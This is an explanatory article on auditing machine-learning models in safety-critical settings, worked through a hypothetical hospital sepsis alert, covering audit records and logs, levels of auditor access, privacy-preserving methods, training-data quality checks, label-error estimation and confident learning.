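# Auditing machine-learning models in safety-critical use: periodic checks of data and models, bias tests and automated audit tools

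## What an audit is and why a learned model needs more than one

An audit of a machine-learning model is a systematic examination of the model, its data and its records against stated criteria, by people who did not build it. Audits matter most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill people. Machine-learning models now help determine which hospital patients need treatment and when cars should brake, and they help suppliers calibrate safety components. Engineers have long inspected brakes and ventilators before they enter service and at intervals afterwards. A model learned from data is harder to inspect because nobody wrote down the rules it follows, and its performance can decline even if its code does not change.

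### How developers train, test and update a model

Many of these models are trained by supervised learning, in which developers supply examples with the right answers. For instance, an invented hospital model, "the example alert", warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each training example pairs an input x (a past patient's pulse, temperature and blood results) with a label y (whether that patient turned out to have sepsis). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe the task formally in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. An unknown function f links inputs to labels, so that y = f(x), and the developers look for a function h that is close to f for new patients as well as those in the examples.

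The function h contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large neural network has millions or billions of them. A loss function measures how far h's answers are from the labels, and a training algorithm repeatedly changes the parameters to reduce this loss. According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by an expert committee of the US National Academies, the loss rarely reaches zero, and even zero loss on the training examples would not guarantee a correct answer for the next patient.

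Before release, the developers test the model on examples they kept out of training. The error rate on those examples estimates the error rate on new patients, as long as the new patients resemble the old ones. Once the model is deployed, the hospital's software sends it each patient's readings, the model returns a score, and a score above some threshold raises an alarm. Eventually the developers collect newer examples, retrain the model, test it again and replace the old version. The old test results then no longer apply to the model in use.

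Each component of conventional software has a written specification that a reviewer can compare with the code. The National Academies committee wrote that the specification for a learned component is its set of training examples. Gaps and errors in the data therefore become gaps and errors in behaviour. One system for telling bears from dogs learned from its training photographs to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Engineers cannot yet find such faults by reading a large network's parameters, so they have to test the model and examine the data.

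The same dependence explains why a model can fail in a new place. Training lowers the average error, often by reducing mistakes on common cases while allowing more on rare ones. If the rare cases become common, the error rate rises. The committee's example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used in a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

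Learned components fall far short of the standards of safety engineering. A National Academies study, which describes the field as of the end of 2024, cites 97.0% correct answers as the best result on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and an error rate of 10⁻⁹ as a common baseline for a safety-critical system. An error rate of 3% is 30 million times larger. The comparison is rough because the first figure is for a component and the second is for a whole system, but it explains the study's advice to build safeguards around the model, such as radar that still works when a camera-based recogniser fails. An auditor therefore has to examine the surrounding system as well as the model.

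One examination before release, however thorough, cannot replace repeated audits. Any estimate of how well a model handles unfamiliar inputs assumes that those used in testing are typical of those to come, and the committee found that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. Some of the evidence exists only once the model is in use. Patients, equipment and treatment also change after deployment, and retraining changes the model itself.

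### What counts as an audit

The word "audit" comes from the Latin *audire*, to hear. In an interview for Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa counted the case of SABRE, an airline booking system that American Airlines developed in 1960, among the earliest audits of this kind. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept disappearing from SABRE's search results and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias". The rivals had no access to the system's code. Metaxa describes AI audits in general as work done from the outside, unlike financial audits, where the company has to hand over its books.

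That description is too narrow for safety-critical use, where the training data take the place of a specification and an auditor who never sees them misses a large part of what needs auditing. Other definitions are broad enough to cover the data. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a recent book, co-written by Metaxa, that defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) includes the inputs, outputs, decision process and quality of the training data in its definition.

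Auditability is the degree to which a system's records, data and access allow such an examination. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes it from transparency, which means that information about the system is available, and explainability, which means that people can follow how the system reaches its outputs. A model too complex for anyone to explain can still be auditable if its owner kept the data, the logs and the history of changes. But even a simple scoring rule that any nurse could follow is hard to audit if the hospital never stored which alarms it raised. The auditors' level of access, from sending queries to reading the code, also limits what they can find.

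Three other activities produce evidence for audits, and people sometimes mistake them for audits. A benchmark test runs a model on a fixed set of tasks and reports a score. A National Academies committee wants more formal tests of this kind for deployed systems, similar to a driving test, and wants experts to keep changing the scenarios so that manufacturers cannot tune a system to the test. A United Nations regulation, R157, already sets scenarios that a car with automatic lane keeping must pass to be approved. Even without such tuning, a score doesn't show whether the test cases resemble the patients or roads the model will encounter, so auditors have to judge that.

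Monitoring measures a deployed model continuously and automatically, for instance by counting the alarms per ward each day. It can show within days that something has changed. In an audit, people use the evidence available at a given time to judge whether the change is harmful and whether the hospital was counting the right thing.

In certification, an outside body confirms that something conforms to a standard, but what it certifies is not always the model. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the way organisations run their AI work. A supplier could hold such a certificate and still sell a sepsis alert that misses half the septic patients on one ward. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) may also be used for other kinds of audit, provided the organisers give special thought to the competence the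 auditors need. An audit of a sepsis alert would need at least a clinician and a statistician.

It matters who carries out an audit. An organisation's own audit team carries out an internal audit, often before release, to improve the product and check that it complies with the rules. Outsiders such as audit firms, researchers or public bodies carry out an external audit. Verma and colleagues note that organisations rarely share internal results with outsiders, and that the public does not regard internal audits as independent. Diakopoulos says that when a product team examines its own work, "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better word than "audit". An internal audit, as the term is used here, therefore needs a separate unit with some power of its own.

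Audits also differ in timing. Before deployment, auditors can test only the use that the developers expect, but they can stage rare and dangerous situations rather than wait for them to occur on a real road. After deployment, they can examine what the system actually did, either at set intervals or in response to an accident. Leaving the first external audit until then is risky because a fault can keep harming people while the auditors work and the developers prepare a fix.

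### From safety cases to standards for learned models

Safety engineers were organising this kind of evidence into safety cases long before machine learning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965; car makers and health services have since adopted it. They stress that engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and keep it current until they retire the system.

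The safety case for the example alert might include the claim that the alert flags at least 80% of septic patients in this hospital. The evidence would be a test on last year's patients, and the context would include the present laboratory equipment and mix of patients. Paterson and colleagues point out that such arguments hold only while their context still applies. If the hospital buys a new blood analyser, the old test no longer supports the claim, even though nobody has refuted it. Periodic audits are a way to find claims that have lost their support like this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accordingly counts logs, drift reports and monitoring results as evidence for a safety case, along with tests and expert judgement.

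The best-known early plan for outside audits of such systems dates from 2021. In it Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, started from a complaint: a survey had found 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, 73 of which included transparency, and principles of this sort gave little practical help to anyone designing or running a system. The twenty authors, among them engineers from NASA, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board and an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re, proposed independent audits built on three requirements:

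- **Assessments** of risk before the system goes into use, covering everyone it may affect.
- **Audit trails**, stored records from which investigators can reconstruct a failure or a near miss.
- **Adherence** to the rules of the place and the industry in which the system works.

They based the audit trail on the flight recorder. A medical device, for example, would store every keypress with a timestamp, along with the sensor data. They based the audit itself on financial accounting. After 1973, US regulators made listed companies adopt common accounting principles in less than 18 months. They envisaged insurers, courts and government agencies as enforcers. Insurers could refuse cover to firms without assessments and logs.

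Much of this still holds, but the analogy with accounting is weak in one respect. Falco and colleagues wanted audit rules with two outcomes, compliant or non-compliant. Such rules work better for checking whether a hospital keeps logs than for judging an error rate, because a sample of patients gives only an estimate with a margin of error, and someone has to decide beforehand how large a margin to accept. Falco and colleagues also wrote that the framework would need testing on working systems, and that minimum specifications for such systems, comparable to a building code, did not yet exist.

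Four years later, the National Academies found that this gap had only partly closed. The committee concluded that guidance on machine learning had progressed, but that government measures alone could not meet the strict demands of safety-critical systems, which still needed new standards, regulations and testing methods. General rules for AI now overlap with much older rules for cars, aircraft and medical devices, and the committee called for aligning the two. It also found that an independent body should analyse incidents in the field, with a process that enforces upgrades to remove the causes, and that developers need realistic test sites and simulations. The committee wanted manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it enters broad use, whereas regulators have often investigated only after accidents.

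The committee combined built-in monitoring of deployed systems with "periodic reevaluation of systems by auditors". It did not say how often auditors should do this or exactly what they should re-evaluate.

### The example alert and its audit

A periodic audit can address that second point by checking suitability, sustainability and bias. Suitability means that the data and the model are right for the task, the people and the conditions of use. Sustainability means that the model stays fit for use, and its owners can still maintain it, as the world and the system change. Bias is a systematic difference in errors or outcomes between groups of people.

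"Sustainability" can also refer to energy and resource use. Verma and colleagues note that the European Commission's expert group on AI included environmental well-being in its requirements for trustworthy AI. A contract that orders a "sustainability audit" should specify which sense applies, because a model that uses very little electricity can still be years out of date.

The example hospital admits 20,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 have sepsis. The alert's sensitivity is the share of these septic patients that it flags, and it must be 80%. At exactly that level, the alert flags 800 septic patients a year and misses 200. Its false positive rate is the share of the other 19,000 patients that it wrongly flags, and each percentage point adds 190 false alarms a year. Group B makes up 10% of patients and group A the rest, so if sepsis is equally common in both, about 100 of the septic patients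 are in group B. The alert could then meet its overall target by flagging 750 of the 900 septic patients in group A and only 50 of the 100 in group B.

A doctor still decides on treatment and can dismiss a false sepsis alarm, but reviewing alarms won't reveal the cases the model missed. The National Academies observed that medical imaging models also commonly enter clinical use as advisers to doctors, while safety engineering generally requires proof before deployment that a system is safe without relying on a person to catch its errors.

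An audit starts with its scope. In a pilot on a model that calibrates a complex safety component, *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) had the auditors plan the audit, map the model's life cycle and only then assess the risks. They left data management out, partly because it belonged to older infrastructure that was already under scrutiny. Auditors of the example alert could not do the same, since its data are its specification. They would work in this order:

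1. **Scope and criteria.** The auditors establish which wards use the alert, what staff do when it fires, what harm an error can cause and where the 80% requirement comes from.
2. **Records and access.** They check that the hospital can produce the model version, the stored alarms and the history of changes.
3. **Training data.** They find out whose records the developers used, how those records defined sepsis, and which patients are missing.
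4. **Suitability.** They measure sensitivity and the false positive rate on the hospital's own patients.
5. **Sustainability.** They compare current patients, equipment and error rates with those at the last audit, and ask whether anyone can still retrain and repair the model.
6. **Bias.** They repeat the measurements for group A and group B separately.
7. **Findings.** They report what fell short of the criteria, who has to correct it and by when, and which events should bring the next audit forward.

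## The records and access an audit depends on

Before auditors can measure how well the example alert works, the hospital and its supplier must give them the records that describe it and let them examine the model. Sometimes nobody kept the records, and sometimes the owners refuse access to protect patients' privacy or their own trade secrets.

### Records that must exist before the audit

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, commissioned a list of what an inspector should look for from an outside expert, Galdon Clavell (2023), in *Checklist for AI Auditing*. Adapted to the example alert, the main items are:

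- The model in use and its earlier versions, each with a number, a date and the settings that produced it. A digital signature over the files lets auditors confirm that nobody has altered them.
- The training data as they stood when the developers used them, or at least a sample kept for audits.
- The preprocessing steps, such as what the software does when a blood result is missing. Without them, auditors cannot turn a patient's record into the numbers that the model received.
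- Test reports that give the patients tested, the threshold and the error rates.
- The intended use, including the score at which staff should act and the situations in which they should not rely on the alert.
- The audit trail, which for a deployed model consists mainly of logs of its inputs, its outputs, staff overrides and what happened to the patients.

Developers often put much of this into two standard documents. A datasheet describes how people collected and processed a dataset, whom it covers and its known limits. A model card describes a model's purpose, design, test results and weaknesses. Auditors can check the claims in these documents rather than take them on trust. If the model card gives a sensitivity of 82%, for example, they can run the signed version on the stored data from the test patients and see whether they get the same result.

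*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither document records what the model did after release. It proposes a common log format, MedLog, with nine fields for every use of a medical model.

### The log entry for one patient

Suppose the example alert warns of sepsis in a patient recovering from surgery, a doctor dismisses the alarm, and the patient turns out to have sepsis. An entry with MedLog's nine fields could look like this:

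| Field | Entry | What auditors could not reconstruct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event 88213, 3 March, 14:05 | Whether the alarm came before the diagnosis |
| Model | Sepsis alert, version 2.3 | Which version gave the score, and which test report applies |
| User | Hourly automatic run, ward 6; alarm sent to the duty doctor | Who received the alarm |
| Target | Coded patient number | Whose outcome to compare with the score, and whether the patient is in group A or B |
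| Inputs | Pulse 112, temperature 38.4 °C, lactate 1.9 mmol/L from 11 hours earlier | Whether a wrong or old reading affected the score |
| Internal artifacts | Pulse and temperature raised the score most | What drove the score at that moment |
| Output | Score 0.46, threshold 0.40, alarm raised | What the model advised, and by what margin |
| Outcome | Sepsis diagnosed 4 March, 02:30 | Whether the alarm was right |
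| Feedback | Dismissed at 14:20: "fever after surgery" | Whether the model or the response to it failed |

Auditors can see from the whole entry that the model was right and that more than twelve hours passed between the alarm and the diagnosis. If the last field were missing, they could not tell whether the doctor had disagreed with the alarm or had never seen it.

MedLog opens a record when the model starts calculating the score, so a record exists even if the calculation fails. The outcome is not yet known, so MedLog attaches later messages to the record through the event number.

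The hospital also has to log the scores that raised no alarm. A MedLog pilot in Vietnam recorded a tetanus model's predictions only when the predicted probability passed 50%. Such a log can reveal false alarms, but the example alert's 200 missed patients would not appear in it. A pilot in an intensive care unit in Bern logged every prediction, one per patient every five minutes, and collected 223,840 records from 212 patients. The example alert would need fewer records per patient. With hourly scores and an average stay of five days, 20,000 admissions would produce 2.4 million entries a year. A New York pilot collected more than that in eight months, with 2.9 million entries.

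The Bern log revealed a fault that nobody at the bedside had noticed. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last laboratory result was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could have mistaken the falling score for a sign of recovery. The model's developers had looked for this kind of problem before deployment and found only a minor effect, but their test left out the periods with missing measurements. Noori and colleagues could find the fault because their records included the age of each result, which is why the entry above gives the age of the lactate value.

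The Bern team stored pointers to the database instead of copying the readings, so that they could add MedLog to the working system with few changes. The pointers work only as long as the database keeps the old values, and the same hospital had replaced its data management system in 2024. Rerunning a language model can't replace storing its output either, because the answer may change. In a San Diego pilot, a language model answered the same questions about patients' records several times, and its answers differed in about one case in six.

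### What developers log in practice

Developers who already use tools for responsible machine learning still log little that would help an auditor. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* examined 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used software libraries for privacy, fairness, explanation or security. The researchers sampled 340 of the projects' 2,937 logging statements, the lines of code that write to a log. Of these, 249 (73.2%) recorded no metric, only information such as debugging messages. Another 48 recorded training settings, 17 recorded performance figures such as accuracy, and 15 recorded the model's parameters. The researchers could not classify the other 11. They found no statement in the sample that recorded a fairness, privacy or explanation metric.

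Some of the projects did calculate such metrics. One saved its fairness results in a separate spreadsheet, which an auditor would find only if they knew where to look.

The researchers also emailed 2,735 contributors to these projects and received 22 answers, 13 from self-described researchers. All 22 agreed that audits need logged performance metrics, and 21 said the same of fairness metrics. But none reported logging measures of individual fairness, which test whether similar people get similar results. One blamed a lack of "top-down commitment". The response rate was only 0.8%, so the survey is weak evidence about developers in general. The code is better evidence, though it comes from open-source projects, and hospital suppliers may keep better logs.

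### Two pilots and a system nobody could fully audit

Records were missing in both of the pilots described in *Pragmatic auditing*, even though the audited organisations belonged to the same consortium as the auditors and cooperated with them.

The first audit concerned the calibration of a safety component, typically an electric actuator that moves a heavy object and has to work at any temperature and on a slope. The model ranks possible settings, and an engineer chooses one and applies it by hand. The product was close to market, but the auditors could not obtain the actual data or all the models from its development because some were no longer accessible. Nobody had logged which settings the engineers chose either, so the auditors could not tell whether the engineers were judging the recommendations or simply taking the first one. They advised the supplier to log the choices and to run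 trials with the list in a different order. Picking the top setting when a better one was further down would show that engineers were relying on the model too much.

The second pilot examined the vision software of GARMI, a robot that assists elderly people. During rehabilitation exercises, a model analyses the patient's face, and the robot stops if the expression indicates pain. The project was at an early stage, and work on its data and models had not yet produced enough documentation to audit the whole system.

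The auditors concluded that "not all systems can be audited", either because owners restrict access to data and code or because the necessary records do not exist. They recommended checking a system against auditability criteria before planning an audit. Two pilots cannot show how common the problem is. But missing records are the harder obstacle because, unlike access, they cannot be supplied later. GARMI's developers still had time to start keeping records.

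For the example alert, auditors could pick 20 of last year's patients at random, ask for their log entries and run the stored model on the stored inputs. If the results differ from the logged scores, at least one record is wrong, and the auditors should find out which before they measure anything else.

### Levels of access and the questions they answer

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-, grey- and white-box access to a model from "outside-the-box" access to information about its development and use. Applied to the example alert, with a row added for staff, their scheme gives:

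| Access | What auditors get | A question they can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | They submit patient readings and see whether an alarm results | What share of septic test patients does the alert flag? |
| Grey-box | Also some internal values, such as the score behind an alarm | How close to the threshold were the missed patients? |
| White-box | All parameters, and the ability to retrain the model | What is the smallest change in readings that would silence a correct alarm? |
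| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Which patients are missing from the data, and which faults did the developers know about? |
| Staff | Interviews with developers, doctors and nurses | Why did the developers choose this threshold, and what happens on the ward when the alarm sounds? |

Researchers disagree about how much access to a model and its records an auditor needs. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues consider black-box access more than enough in many cases and compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting every part. They argue that training data alone cannot show whether a hiring model discriminates, because the same data can produce both discriminatory and non-discriminatory models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum, because it gives evidence about the specific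 system being audited.

Casper and colleagues reply that queries can reveal failures, but no finite number of them can rule failures out without further assumptions. White-box access makes the search much more efficient. In a neural network, auditors can calculate the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each reading, and follow it towards an input that makes the model fail. With black-box access, they have to estimate the gradient from many queries. Much of the evidence for this advantage comes from image and language models. Thorough analysis of a large network's inner workings was also still an open problem when Casper and colleagues wrote.

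How much access auditors need depends on what they are trying to find out. Black-box access is enough to check the 80% requirement, provided they have data on representative patients with reliable diagnoses. It would also let them discover that the alert misses half the septic patients in group B. To find out why, they would probably need the training data and access to the people who prepared it. Black-box access alone is therefore not enough for a safety-critical audit, which has to trace the causes of errors as well as count them.

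### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020) observe in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that making a system auditable usually reduces privacy somewhat. A log like the one above contains diagnoses and can reveal how individual doctors work. The obvious remedy is to give auditors less data or disguised data. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested several ways to do this. They trained models to predict reoffending and public health insurance coverage, measured the differences between racial groups on the full audit data, then measured them again on reduced or altered data.

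Small samples often gave misleading results. When the true difference between groups in the reoffending model was 7 percentage points, the wrong group appeared disadvantaged in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and in 25% of samples of 500. Synthetic data (artificial records generated to resemble real ones) did worse. They understated every real disparity, and one of the four generators made even highly biased models look fair.

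Totals with a little random noise worked much better. In this method, a form of differential privacy, the owner counts the right and wrong flags in each group and adds noise to each count, so that the published figures reveal very little about any one person. A smaller value of the parameter ε gives more privacy but adds more noise. With the method Zaccour and colleagues used, the noise changes a count by 1/ε on average. If the example alert flags 50 of the 100 septic patients in group B, the published count would typically be off by 2 at ε = 0.5, which hardly matters. At ε = 0.05 it would typically be off by 20, and the auditors might see 30 or 70. Auditors can therefore use noisy totals for a first check if the owner chooses ε to suit the smallest group, but they cannot use them to find out why an error occurred.

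Model owners also worry about trade secrets. Of the kinds of access that Cen and colleagues compare, a description of the training procedure reveals the most. Even with black-box access, someone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model, so Cen and colleagues suggest capping the number of queries.

The most mature way to keep a model confidential during an audit is to bring the auditors to it. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors for on-site visits to nuclear facilities, and to financial auditors, whose contracts and professional rules require them to keep information confidential. On-site review needs no new technology. Secure environments also exist for patient data. The Bern team, for example, sent its encrypted records to one at ETH Zurich for analysis. Remote access that lets auditors run white-box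 tests without copying the parameters is less developed. In 2024 its design was still a research problem, partly because an auditor could work out the parameters from some combinations of answers.

Special hardware can reduce the need for trust. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. It also produces a signed statement of which program ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype in which the model owner and the auditor load the model, the test data and the test program into such an environment and publish only the results. The prototype ran standard tests on the language model Llama 3.1, but it is still some way from routine use in hospitals.

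Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee through zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) explain that the software rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, C. The owner then proves that C(x, w) = y, where x is the input, y the output and w the secret. For the example alert, x could be a test patient's readings, y the score and w the parameters. Before the proof, the owner publishes a commitment, a value that fixes w without revealing it, and so cannot swap in a better model for the audit. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs for audits on request.

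In 2026 the technique was advancing quickly but remained experimental for large models:

- Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, needed 41–59 seconds to prove the main operations of language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. Checking a proof took under half a second. These proofs concern the finished model's answers, and proving the whole training process remained prohibitively expensive.
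- *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) judged even proofs of a model's answers impractical at tens of billions of parameters.
- *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) places proofs of training at the prototype stage. One system it covers can prove that a decision tree, a much simpler kind of model, met fairness constraints during training.

A sepsis alert can be far smaller than a language model, so proofs may become practical for it sooner. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) put the cost of proving the training of one small image model at $2,417. It also notes that auditors need separate evidence that the input data are valid and that the preprocessing was correct. A proof would not reveal, for example, that the hospital had recorded the wrong diagnoses, so somebody has to compare the data with the patients' notes.

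Cost is also an objection to keeping the records at all. *Pragmatic auditing* found that leaving the audit until the end of development raises the cost of compliance considerably, because the causes of failures are harder to trace by then. Noori and colleagues suggest saving on storage by keeping full detail during pilots and after major updates, and only a sample at other times. Sampling is risky for small groups. If the example hospital kept the entries of a random 10% of patients, it would have entries for about 100 of the year's 1,000 septic patients, including only about 10 from group B. It would do better to keep a short entry for every score, with the inputs, output and outcome, and sample only the bulky internal artifacts.

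## Auditing the training data

The training data serve as the example alert's specification, so auditors check them for gaps, errors, and requirements that belong to another system, as they would with any specification. At the University of York, Paterson and colleagues developed a method for this called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). In the third of its six stages, developers write requirements for the data, explain why data that meet them would be enough for a safe model, and check the data against the requirements.

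Training data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Relevant data resemble what the system will meet in use. Complete data cover every condition known to affect the model, such as fog. Balanced data contain enough examples of each class, such as each type of road sign. Accurate data have measurements and labels that are correct within stated limits. An auditor must also check where the data came from, whether the test set repeats the training set, how old the records are and whether anyone has tampered with them.

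### Origin and permission

The auditors start with the source of the records and the hospital's right to use them. For the example alert, they would ask which law or ethics approval allowed the hospital to pass patient records to the supplier, and whether it covered training a commercial product. They would also ask who or what produced the labels, because a doctor's diagnosis, a billing code and a rule applied to blood results can give the same patient different labels.

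Records also change before they reach the model. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides data management into collection, preprocessing, augmentation (adding artificial or altered examples) and analysis. Auditors need to know which of these steps each record went through. In two large collections of chest X-rays, for instance, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and a fault in such software can cause the same labelling error for every report with similar wording. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that publishers document the program, its version, its rules and how it handled uncertain phrases.

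Even popular datasets can lack this basic information. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited 400,000 scanned documents that researchers have used since 2015 to train and test document classifiers. The documents came from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Nobody had published definitions of the 16 categories or recorded who assigned the labels, so Larson and Leach had to write definitions before they could identify wrong labels. They also found sensitive personal data in 15,956 documents, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. People had to search for these by hand, because the weakest of four detection programs missed about 30% of the documents that contained such a number.

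### Relevance, completeness and balance

The worked example for AMLAS is a model that recognises road signs for a self-driving car in the UK. One safety requirement is that it correctly detects a stop sign in 95% of the video frames where the sign is within 80 metres. Paterson and colleagues derive five data requirements and describe the evidence that developers might offer for each. The last column lists questions an auditor could still ask.

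| Property | Requirement | Developers' evidence | An auditor's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent those from the car's own camera | Another camera took them, with comparable performance and identical resolution | Does the model do equally well on images from the car's camera? |
| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so staff must remove irrelevant signs | Which UK signs never appear in Germany? |
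| Completeness | Images cover each viable combination of listed conditions | Heavy rain was too rare, so developers added synthetic images | Does the synthetic rain look like real rain to this camera? |
| Balance | Each sign in the Highway Code has the same number of images | Developers merged rare wildlife signs into one class and dropped surplus speed signs | Does the car ever need to tell the merged signs apart? |
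| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | Staff received training, and someone checked a random sample | How large was the sample, and how many boxes were wrong? |

The completeness requirement is the hardest to meet. The listed conditions are rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, with three or four levels each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations for every type of sign. Some are not viable, but it's unlikely that anyone will photograph all the rest. It is more practical to count the images for each pair of levels, such as heavy rain with a half-hidden sign. There are only 183 such pairs, and the developers can next collect images for any pair that has none. For the example alert, the conditions would include ward, age, group, type of blood analyser and missing laboratory results.

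Judging training data to be relevant assumes, as testing does, that new cases will resemble the old ones. Larson and Leach tested models on documents from other sources, where this assumption fails. Models that used only the page image lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy, while models that used the text lost 3 to 4.

Because sepsis is rare, developers may copy the septic records to balance the data. If they do so before setting aside the test set, copies of one patient's record can end up in both the training and test sets. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a guide to certifying low-risk uses, lists this mistake among common pitfalls. Data with equal numbers of septic and non-septic patients can also still have too few septic patients from group B.

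Under AMLAS, the data for a model's final test don't have to be balanced and will tend to over-represent difficult but realistic cases. Results on such data help find weaknesses, but they don't estimate how the model performs on the average patient.

### Estimating the share of wrong labels

Suppose the auditors draw 400 records at random from the alert's training data. Clinicians reread the notes and find 12 wrong labels, which gives an estimated error rate of 3%. The Wilson interval gives the margin of error and suits small percentages. If p is the share of wrong labels in the sample, n is the number of records and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

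(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If 3% of the labels in a sample of 400 are wrong, the confidence interval for the error rate in the full dataset runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. If the audit criteria allowed at most 5% wrong labels, this sample would not quite be enough to show that the data comply.

The sample gives a much less precise estimate for group B, which contributes about 40 of the 400 records. If 3 of the 12 wrong labels were among them, the estimated error rate would be 7.5%, with an interval from 2.6% to 19.9%. Even if none of the 40 labels were wrong, the true rate could be as high as 8.8%.

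Auditors could solve this with a stratified sample, deciding beforehand how many records to draw from each group, such as 200. If 5 labels in group A and 15 in group B were wrong, the estimated error rates would be 2.5% and 7.5%, and the interval for group B would narrow to 4.6–12.0%. To get the overall rate, the auditors weight each group's rate by its true share of the data, which gives 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 7.5% = 3%. Dividing the 20 wrong labels by the 400 records would give 5%, which is too high because group B is over-represented in the sample.

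They should stratify by label as well. A random sample of 400 would contain about 20 septic patients, perhaps 2 of them from group B, yet errors in the septic labels do the most damage. An error rate of 3% in a year's 20,000 records means 600 wrong labels, compared with only 1,000 septic patients. If all 600 were patients without sepsis who were recorded as septic, more than a third of the recorded sepsis cases would be false. If they were septic patients recorded as healthy, the model would learn to miss the cases it is meant to detect. The auditors therefore have to report the two kinds of error separately.

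The Wilson interval accounts only for sampling error, and reviewers make mistakes too. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites day-to-day error rates of 3–5% for radiologists, and disagreement between them near 25% in certain tasks. A single reviewer with a similar error rate could have mistakenly judged all 12 labels to be wrong. It is safer to have two clinicians review each record without seeing the original label or each other's answer, and a third resolve any disagreements.

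Larson and Leach compared a sample with a full review. Seven student volunteers checked all 400,000 documents over about two years, and the project lead reviewed every label they marked as wrong or uncertain. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, many of which were really memos. An earlier sample of 16,000 training documents had given an error rate 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points lower than the full review of the same part of the data, a larger gap than sampling error would explain. Larson and Leach suspect that people who read a whole category notice more borderline cases and patterns.

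### Finding wrong labels with algorithms

A sample estimates how many labels are wrong but finds only a few of them. To find more, auditors can use an algorithm to pick out suspicious records for people to review. A widely used one is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, built from older ideas. Applied to the example alert, it works like this:

1. The auditors split the records into, say, five parts. They train a model on four parts and use it to predict the fifth, and repeat this until every record has a prediction from a model that never saw it.
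2. For each label, they average the probability that the model gives to that label over all records carrying it. Suppose patients labelled septic get an average sepsis probability of 0.35, and patients labelled non-septic get an average non-sepsis probability of 0.97. These averages become the thresholds.
3. They compare each record with the thresholds. A patient labelled non-septic has a sepsis probability of 0.42, which is above 0.35, and a non-sepsis probability of 0.58, which is below 0.97. The algorithm counts this patient as probably septic. If both probabilities had passed their thresholds, the higher one would have decided.
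4. The counts form a table of given labels against probable labels. After scaling it to the real number of records with each label, the auditors can read off an estimate of how many labels are wrong in each direction.
5. Clinicians review the suspects, starting with those whose given label looks least likely compared with the alternative.

The thresholds matter because sepsis is rare, and a model seldom gives a rare condition a high probability. A simpler rule that flags a record only when the model gives another label a higher probability than the recorded one would have missed the patient in step 3.

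Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This assumption fails if, for example, a hospital's doctors miss sepsis more often in group B. The model in step 1 also learns from the labels being checked, so it can learn their errors.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to ten well-known test sets of images, text and sound to estimate how common wrong labels are. Five paid workers reviewed each flagged label that was checked, and it counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels checked were wrong, as were at least 3.3% of all labels. For ImageNet's 50,000 photographs, the overall figure was about 6%. The overall figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had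 passed.

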